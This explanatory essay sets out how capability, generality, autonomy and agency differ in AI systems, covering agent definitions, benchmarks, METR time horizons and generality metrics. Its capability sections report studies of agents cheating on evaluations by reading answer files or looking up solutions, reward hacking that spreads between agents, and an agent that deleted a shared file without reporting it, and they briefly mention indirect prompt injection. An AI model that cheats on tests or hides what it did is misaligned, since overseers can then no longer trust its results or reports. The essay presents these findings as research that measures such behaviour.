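# Capability, generality, autonomy and agency as separate properties of AI systems

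## The four properties and where the words came from

When people ask which artificial intelligence (AI) system is more advanced, they combine at least four properties into a single scale. Capability is how well a system can perform a given task with suitable prompting and equipment. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated level of performance. Autonomy is how far the system, as deployed, operates without human involvement. Agency is how far its behaviour is organised around bringing about outcomes and adapts when circumstances change.

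Four systems show how far these properties can diverge. A top program for the board game Go beats every human professional and can do nothing else. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, and may do so for ten years without anyone touching it. A chatbot answers questions about law, cooking and calculus, but only when someone types one, and the answer changes nothing until the reader acts on it. A coding agent takes an instruction such as "fix this bug", reads the files, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, it tries something else, and it may work for hours before a person looks at the result.

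| | Capability at its main task | Generality | Autonomy | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Above any human | One game | Plays unaided, but someone starts each game | Strong, within the board |
| Thermostat | Reliable at a trivial task | One task | Years without attention | Minimal: one rule, one target |
| Chatbot | High on many questions | Very wide | Low: waits for each message | Low: one reply at a time |
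| Coding agent | High at programming | Wide, mostly within software | Hours between human checks | High: changes its plan when a step fails |

A different machine ranks first in each column: the Go program for capability, the chatbot for generality, the thermostat for autonomy and the coding agent for agency. Some of the entries are open to argument. The Go program may deserve as high a mark for agency as the coding agent, at least within the game, because every move it makes serves the aim of winning and responds to what the opponent has just done. Capability also means little until the task is specified, since the thermostat is better than a chatbot at holding a room at 20 degrees. However these doubts are settled, no single order holds in all four columns. Each row of the table is a profile made up of separate entries, and it contains information that would be lost in a single rank.

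### Language models, scaffolds and AI agents

The chatbot and the coding agent may well contain the same language model, which is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes such a model in its basic form as stateless, meaning that it maps a prompt to a response and retains nothing afterwards. Chatbot software therefore sends the earlier conversation back to the model with every new message.

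People use the term "AI agent" for a model combined with a scaffold, the software engineers add to give the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model's response contains a request for a tool, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

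A company can therefore raise a product's autonomy without retraining the model, by letting the cycle run longer or no longer requiring a person to approve each command. Capability may rise too, because a model that runs its own code can catch mistakes it would otherwise leave in.

Plenty of older software also runs in a loop. Foster's example is the Kubernetes operator, a program that watches a cluster of computers and corrects any departure from the state its owner has specified. Like a thermostat, it works without supervision, but a developer wrote the corrective steps beforehand. An agent built on a language model can take a goal in ordinary language and work out steps that nobody wrote for it. Foster calls the first behaviour policy execution and the second policy generation. The difference helps explain why the thermostat and the coding agent differ so much in agency although both run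 unattended.

### "Agent" before the language models

Computer scientists used the word "agent" decades before anyone applied it to a language model. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces its use in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues, who described the basic unit of their programming model as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". That is close to the opposite of what the word now suggests. Some twenty years later, Hewitt remarked that agent researchers are embarrassed by the question of what an agent is, just as other AI researchers are embarrassed by the question of what intelligence is.

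Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, repeat that remark near the start of their survey of the field. They worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and so they separated two usages. On the weak notion, which they thought fairly uncontentious, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people, and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
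- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals instead of merely responding.

The strong notion keeps all of this and adds mental concepts. Researchers who favour it design or describe their systems in terms of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and a few also use emotions. Wooldridge and Jennings defend this practice using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. But almost anything can be described this way. They cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently describe as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody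 wants it to. Shoham says this description "does not buy us anything", because anyone who understands the switch has a simpler account of it.

They avoid this by reserving the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description needs mental vocabulary. But which description is simplest depends partly on how much the observer knows about the mechanism. A device's user could therefore consider it an agent while its designer considers it a circuit, which makes the definition awkward to use for comparing two systems.

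Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, a 1996 workshop paper that Springer published the following year, reviews ten definitions of an agent, repeatedly asking whether a payroll program would qualify. Several of the definitions do not clearly exclude it. The paper's own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense and act on that environment over time, to pursue its own agenda, and to affect what it later senses through its actions. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally alter its later input, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrected text as the user typed might qualify.

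A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, and so does a bacterium. They accepted such cases as a consequence of having a definition at all, writing, "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." They also allowed that the class was too large to be of much use, and suggested marking out smaller classes by adding properties such as learning, mobility or communication. The class is so large partly because "its own agenda" is a weak requirement, since goals that a designer has built in count as the system's own.

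Their test still works reasonably well on current software. A coding agent passes easily, since each command changes the files it will read next. A chatbot that answers only one prompt looks much like the payroll program. A chatbot in a long conversation is harder to judge, because each reply influences what the user types next.

Most students met a looser definition of "agent". The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Franklin and Graesser say 200 colleges and universities were using in 1995, devotes its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, to the subject. Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent there as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands, motors or output on a screen. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program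 is an agent. Russell and Norvig had more or less conceded this beforehand. They offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a line between agents and everything else, and they treated a clock as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* uses a pocket calculator instead, and adds that viewing it as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

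In the preface to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig call the intelligent agent the book's main unifying theme and define AI as the study of agents. That works well as a plan for a textbook, but it also means that calling an AI system an agent in this sense doesn't distinguish it from any other AI system.

In a footnote to the same chapter in the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig note that "autonomy" has come to mean something like not being under a human's immediate control, and that they use it in a stronger sense. They call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than the knowledge its designer built in, determines what it does. Their example is a clock whose maker knew that the owner would fly to Australia on a certain date and set the hands to jump at the right moment. The clock behaves perfectly, but the intelligence seems to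 belong to the maker. They also imagine a chess player that looks up every move in a gigantic prepared table, and say it has no autonomy, however well it plays. A thermostat that has run untouched for ten years has a great deal of autonomy by the definition at the head of this section, but none by Russell and Norvig's, because its single rule came from the factory.

### "General" as the opposite of "narrow"

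The vocabulary of generality has a separate origin. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that new technologies could set off an arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. AI researchers took no notice of the term at the time.

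They got it from a second, independent coinage. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the non-profit research institute MIRI, explains that the title had to change because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". Goertzel asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed Artificial General Intelligence, which became the book's title. Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and IBM dates it to 2007. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term caught on among computer scientists who were frustrated by what they saw as a narrowing of their field.

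The term "strong AI" already existed, and the reasons for not using it help explain the difference between capability and generality. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel points out that the opposite of strong is weak, and that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is a rather strong chess player. Its limitation is its narrow range. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel grants that no real system will ever be totally general, so generality comes in degrees, and says he later wrote a formal definition that separates the generality of an intelligence from the degree of that intelligence.

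The book's own description of AGI included the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn new ones, which is generality with some learning added. It also included "autonomous self-control". Some autonomy was therefore part of AGI almost from the start, long before the term appeared in contracts and law.

### "Agentic", and the case for "agenticness"

Language models brought the two vocabularies together. From 2023, many developers were connecting models to tools and running them in loops, and "agentic", meaning agent-like, became the usual adjective for the resulting systems. Bent quotes several definitions from that period. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2024 of systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, required only that a language model decide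 an application's control flow, meaning which step the program runs next. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, described a grey zone between prompting a model once, which is clearly not enough to make an agent, and a system that is clearly an agent because it plans, uses tools and works through many steps on high-level instructions.

Other researchers proposed a scale rather than a boundary. On the scale that Bent takes from Shavit and colleagues (2023), a system is more agentic the more it can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. This definition combines all four properties, so two systems could get the same score for quite different reasons. Achieving complex goals takes capability, coping with complex environments takes some generality, adapting while pursuing a goal is part of agency, and needing little supervision is autonomy.

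Writers conflate autonomy and agency more often than any other pair of these properties, partly because of the 1995 survey. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that only the weak one of Wooldridge and Jennings's two notions survived, with the emphasis on autonomy and goal-directedness. People then began using ranks of autonomy, such as the levels of driving automation, as shorthand for agency. Wilson and colleagues object that autonomy itself has several dimensions, since a robot can manage alone on an orderly factory floor but be helpless in a crowded street, or find its own way while people still choose where it goes. Yet they also say that autonomy and intentionality, meaning action that rests on a system's own beliefs and desires, are somewhat interchangeable when describing an action, which again links autonomy with agency.

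Foster, too, lists autonomy as one of the four marks of an agentic system, along with persistence, goal-direction and an open environment, and explains it as deciding when to act instead of only answering requests. In her 2026 talk *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has worked on agents since the 1990s, instead ties autonomy to priorities, and agency to sensing, action and memory. She defines an agent as any vector of change, as in "chemical agent", and says a chatbot built on a language model is "by no means autonomous". So a coding agent that works through the night on a task someone else chose is highly autonomous if judged by whether people were involved, but much less so if judged by whose priorities it served.

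Bent proposes replacing "agency" with "agenticness". "Agency", Bent argues, carries philosophical and sociological weight because it refers to a being's capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully within a social or moral framework, and an engineer describing software should not have to take a position on that. "Agenticness" is meant to cover only the degree to which a system shows the features people associate with agents. Bent sets three minimum requirements: the system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a representation of the state of things that persists between interactions. Basic chatbots fail the first requirement, and the thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser count as an agent, would fail the second because it does not plan.

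Many readers do hear a claim about minds in "agency", which is a good reason to consider the new word. But we can keep the older word and avoid that claim by defining agency in terms of behaviour, as the working definition and most formal measures do, and treating whether a system wants anything as a separate question. Changing the word also doesn't separate the properties. Bent includes autonomy among the five dimensions of agenticness, so a system can become more agentic on that scale simply because its operator has stopped checking its work.

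## Capability: what a system can do, and what it tends to do

The claim that a model can pass the bar exam means more than that it once did. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin ask what "model M is able to do X" means. They draw their answer from a long philosophical debate about what it is for a person to be able to do something.

A program that ignores its input and picks every next word at random will eventually print the right answer to any question, but hardly anyone would say it can answer questions. To have an ability, a system must succeed reliably over a range of cases. Failure is ambiguous too. If someone who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries misjudges a vase in a dark room, the fault may lie with the lighting. When a language model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have chosen a poor prompt.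 The model may also not have attempted the task, as when a model trained to be harmless refuses to answer.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that most researchers already work with a rough definition: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions, such as the prompt and the tools it has. This definition allows for abilities hidden by bad conditions, such as sight in a dark room or a model's skill under a poor prompt, but it also counts coincidental successes. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition. Real tests have gone wrong in similar ways. BERT, an early language model, scored well on deciding whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when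 researchers built examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. GPT-4 had memorised much of a public dataset that researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. On their account, M is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds in doing X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. They call this directedness "trying" (their quotation marks). They also propose a test for it, which is that the output should change if and only if the input changes in a way that matters to the task. If a model is really adding, replacing 23 with 24 will turn 57 into 58, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will make no difference. The model instructed to output 57 will still output 57 after the numbers change.

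An evaluator who follows this account runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for "trying", and measures how often the rest succeed. This excludes refusals instead of counting them as failures. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that very little evidence remains if the evaluator discards nearly everything. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so the evaluator has no irrelevant changes to try. No test of behaviour can distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs for every input. Telling them apart may require looking at the computation inside the model.

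This definition makes ability easier to establish than inability. One set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds shows that it can do X, but a hundred failures don't rule out that an undiscovered prompt would work better. The search for such conditions is called elicitation, and a model is under-elicited when its test results fall short of what it could do. A claim that a model can't do something should therefore include how hard people tried to elicit it.

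Whether a model has a capability also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network and treat the scaffold as a background condition. If a content filter blocked every harmful answer, the product could not give one, but the network would still have the ability. They call this choice largely a matter of convention, and think a sufficiently complex scaffold is better treated as creating a new model.

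### From a benchmark score to a capability claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Evaluators make several choices when they infer a system's ability from its score, and each choice can lead them to underestimate or overestimate that ability.

Evaluators choose a sample of tasks to represent the ability they want to measure, but the match is never exact. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, met the group's "employee standard". A score may also reflect memory rather than ability if the tasks or their answers were in the training data.

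Performance also depends on the prompt. Harding and Sharadin note that models do better on a variety of tasks when the prompt contains a few solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, researchers improved results significantly just by changing how software split the text into tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

Longer tasks need a scaffold as well. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests a new model. Staff first run the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then move to a larger, separate test set. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens, because running out halfway through a task doesn't show that the model couldn't do it.

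A score can depend heavily on the number of attempts and how they are counted. METR runs each task six times and uses the success rate. If an evaluator instead counted a task as solved when any of six independent attempts succeeded, a model with a 30% chance per attempt would appear to solve 88% of such tasks. An average can also hide differences between tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so "succeeds half the time" described its performance poorly on most individual tasks.

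The largest errors may now come from scoring. Automatic checks are easy to run, but METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Agents can also pass a check by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited every run. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Cheating inflated some individual scores as much as fivefold. Models looked up published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews transcripts by hand for this reason. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

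A published score can understate what a model can do if the prompts or scaffold were weak, and overstate it if the model had memorised answers or cheated without being detected.

### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and they stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR's time horizon instead measures capability by task length, which has no upper limit. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete successfully half the time.

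METR first needs human times. For most tasks it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. If $t$ is the human time, the predicted chance of success is

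$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers that make the curve fit the model's results best. A larger $b$ means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when $a=b\ln t$, so the 50% horizon is $h_{50}=e^{a/b}$. Setting the chance to 80% gives $h_{80}=h_{50}\cdot 4^{-1/b}$. With $b=1$, for instance, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a one-hour horizon at 80%. METR finds very similar trends at both levels, which in this formula means that $b$ has stayed roughly constant while the whole curve has moved towards longer tasks.

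The horizon measures how difficult a task is, but because it is expressed as a length of time, it is easily misread as how long an agent can work alone. Metavert's online summary *METR Benchmarking*, for example, discusses it under the heading "Exponential Growth in Agent Autonomy". METR explicitly rejects that reading, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. How long a deployed agent runs between human checks is a matter of autonomy and depends partly on what its operator allows.

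METR published its newest estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the journalist Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still fell short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement. METR had warned in May that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November suite adds much longer tasks.

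The trend deserves more confidence than any single horizon estimate. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January on a new suite with new software, the figures shifted somewhat but mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error. Metavert reports that METR later lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12.0 to correct a statistical mistake. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

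Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Between about two and thirty minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with the time humans needed, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the assumption held fairly well, so the problem mainly affects how we interpret the progress of older models.

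All of this concerns well-specified tasks, mostly in software. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a system's time horizon is a poor guide to its generality.

### Capability and propensity

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do treat cheating as contamination and remove it from the score. Others measure cheating itself as a propensity, meaning something the model tends to do. One benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then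 finished without reporting the deletion.

Rates across the 20 models ran from 0.8% to 62.8%. A selection from Gray Swan's page and Faisal's report gives an idea of the spread:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
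| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating doesn't simply rise with capability. The two models that lead Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are near the top of this table, where the cheating rates are lowest. The table can't establish that better models cheat less, although the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 fits that, because the developers differ in much besides the capability of their models. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that training has a good deal to do with how often a model cheats. The margins of error are also too wide to rank the models precisely. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%.

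AISI's results also support this. Every model in its analysis of hacking exercises sometimes attempted to cheat, and more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training substantially shape the behaviour. Misbehaviour is also too broad a category to measure with one number. On Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest.

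Propensity also depends heavily on the situation. Kouremetis found that the strictest instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they had the opposite effect in four models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents shared a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated when the record marked the teammate's cheat as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, against 32% for those that had seen an empty record. This suggests that the examples made agents more inclined to cheat, though they may also have taught some of them a trick.

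A model can do something if there are any conditions under which it reliably succeeds, so an evaluator testing this may search for the most favourable prompt. A claim that a model tends to do something concerns how often it does so under conditions that someone has to specify, so there is no best prompt to search for. A cheating rate from Gray Swan's scenarios applies to a company's own use only as far as that use resembles the scenarios.

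What a system can do and what it tends to do still affect each other. A model that can't find the loophole will rarely cheat, whatever its inclinations, so a low cheating rate is weaker evidence about the inclinations of a weak model than of a strong one. AISI adds that more capable models may find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

### Whether "trying" brings agency back in

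Harding and Sharadin's definition may seem to undermine the separation of capability from agency. If a model can do something only when it would succeed if it "tried", perhaps only agents can have capabilities. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, describe a common-sense distinction that supports this worry. A vase's fragility is a passive power because it concerns what will happen to the vase, while playing chess is an active power tied to the player's beliefs, desires and intentions. They also argue that agents build their abilities through practice, adjusting what they do in response to feedback. In their view, systems trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, can have abilities of this kind, but systems built from logical rules can't.

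Harding and Sharadin reply that they take no position on whether models are agents. They point out that people already say an enzyme is unable to digest a protein, or warmer air is able to hold more moisture, without thinking of either as an agent. These examples don't quite answer the objection, because nobody explains the enzyme's ability by what it would do if it tried. Their better reply is that a model's "trying" means only that a certain explanation predicts its output well. They compare this with Dennett's approach, and say it doesn't matter whether this deserves to be called trying.

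An output can be directed at a task in Harding and Sharadin's sense with almost no behaviour organised around reaching an outcome. A critic could still see the test for "trying" as a small test of agency, since it checks whether the output changes when the circumstances do. But a pocket calculator passes the test, because its answer changes when a digit is changed and stays the same when the calculator is turned upside down. If a key sticks and the sum comes out wrong, the calculator does nothing to correct it.

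The argument from practice is also weaker for language models than for people. Kasirzadeh and McGeer grant that an exact copy of a skilled creature would have the same skills without having practised, but add that living things lose abilities they stop using. A network whose parameters stay fixed doesn't lose abilities through disuse. How it acquired an ability may matter for other questions, such as responsibility, but an evaluator can establish that the network has the ability without answering those questions.

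Capability and agency are harder to separate on long tasks. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging complex software in which each fix reveals a new problem, and an AI system that couldn't change its plan after a failure would make little progress. Being capable at such tasks therefore requires some agency. When the time horizon grows from minutes to a working week, some of the growth may come from better programming and some from better recovery from mistakes, and we can't tell from the horizon alone how much comes from each.

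## Generality: how many kinds of task

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they give little idea of how well the same system would translate a contract or plan a menu. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, which depends on how well it has to do each one. People often leave that level unstated, so two people assuming different levels can rank the same systems in opposite orders without either being wrong.

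Suppose there are five tasks, equally weighted and scored from 0 to 100. A specialist scores 100 on the first and 0 on the others, while a generalist scores 20 on each.

| | Scores | Average | Tasks passed at a threshold of 50 | Tasks passed at a threshold of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalist | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

Someone who needs only rough work might set the threshold at 15, where the generalist can do five times as many tasks as the specialist. For someone who has no use for a result below 50, the specialist can do one task and the generalist can't do any. The ranking reverses just above 20, which the average doesn't show.

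The averages agree because an average adds up the counts at every threshold. Let $G(\tau)$ be the number of tasks, out of $n$, on which a system scores at least $\tau$. Then

$$\text{average score}=\frac{1}{n}\int_0^{100}G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The specialist passes one of the five tasks at every threshold up to 100, and the generalist passes all five at every threshold up to 20. The area is 100 in both cases, and dividing by five gives each system an average score of 20. The average therefore can't distinguish depth from breadth, however carefully the tasks are chosen.

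The evaluator also chooses the list of tasks. If the first task is chess and the evaluator splits it into openings, endgames, puzzles, fast games and slow games, there are now nine tasks. The specialist passes five of them at either threshold and its average rises to about 56, although the system hasn't changed. So a generality score depends on a threshold, a list of tasks and a set of weights, and the main proposals for measuring generality differ mostly in how they choose these.

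### Every environment a computer could run

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid picking a list by counting every task there could be. They describe intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn this into a formula. An environment is anything that exchanges signals with the agent. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. Chess fits this pattern, and so does a game of guessing how many of two coins will land heads. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

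$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which total reward can't exceed 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

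The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8 most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider the preference for simple explanations part of intelligence, so they choose weights that let an agent with this preference do well on average.

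Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, takes the most promising one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learner would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks higher because it exploits simple regularities in almost every environment.

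The ranking is sensible, but agents can earn the same score in different ways. Full reward in a single environment of three bits adds $2^{-3}$, or 1/8. Half the reward in two such environments also adds 1/8, and so does full reward in eight environments of six bits each. The weighted sum merges depth and breadth, just as the average did for the five tasks. This isn't a mistake, since Legg and Hutter wanted one definition of intelligence as a whole, but it makes the formula unsuitable for measuring the two separately.

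The formula also doesn't quite get rid of the choice of weights. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on a "reference machine". They point out that changing the machine changes $K$ by no more than a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But $K$ is in an exponent, so a shift of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that with the right machine, an agent's score can depend almost entirely on any one environment we choose. If that environment were chess, Deep Blue would score very highly. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the formula as one member of a large family of weighted measures, and calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

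$K$ also cannot be computed exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure is a theoretical definition nobody can apply directly to a real system.

### Success against difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) replace the single number with two. Any system with limited resources will fail at something, so they call a system fully general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty. To apply this definition, every item in a test needs a difficulty $h$. In a memory test for rats, for example, $h$ is the number of scents the rat has to remember.

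They then plot $\psi(h)$, the share of items of difficulty $h$ that the system gets right. Their "capability" is the area under this curve, $\Psi=\int_0^\infty\psi(h)\,dh$, which measures how far up the difficulty scale a system gets over the whole pool of items, rather than its skill at one task. Generality depends on the curve's shape:

$$S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}\qquad\text{generality}=\frac{1}{S}$$

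$S$, called the spread, is zero if the system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every harder one. It grows as the system's successes and failures overlap more in difficulty.

To apply this to the five tasks, suppose each contains items of every difficulty from 0 to 10. The specialist gets everything right on one task in five, so its success rate is 0.2 at every difficulty. Suppose the generalist gets its 20 points by solving the easiest fifth of the items in every task, so its success rate is 1 up to a difficulty of 2 and 0 above that. Both have a capability of 2, but the specialist's spread is 4, which gives it a generality of 0.25, while the generalist's spread is 0, which makes its generality infinite. This method separates capability from generality, which the average did not, and it doesn't require a threshold.

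These two numbers don't always detect breadth, though. A third system that solved a random fifth of the items in every task would also have a success rate of 0.2 at every difficulty. It would get the same two numbers as the specialist, even though it succeeds in all five tasks. The spread measures how well difficulty predicts success, which usually goes with breadth because a specialist fails easy items outside its field.

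Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measures on people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to complete series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series of that kind but failed on simple series with other patterns, so they had high capability but less generality than most of the people. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so a person's score on one was almost useless for predicting their score on the other.

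The results depend on how one defines difficulty. For 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, the correlation was −0.32 with one definition and 0.11 with another. So the evaluator has to choose a difficulty scale instead of a threshold. This is probably an improvement for memory tests, where one can count the things to remember, but less so for writing a novel.

### Lists drawn from human abilities

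Most recent proposals take their tasks from what people can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, all at Google DeepMind, arrange AI systems in a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Their examples date from 2023:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
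| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

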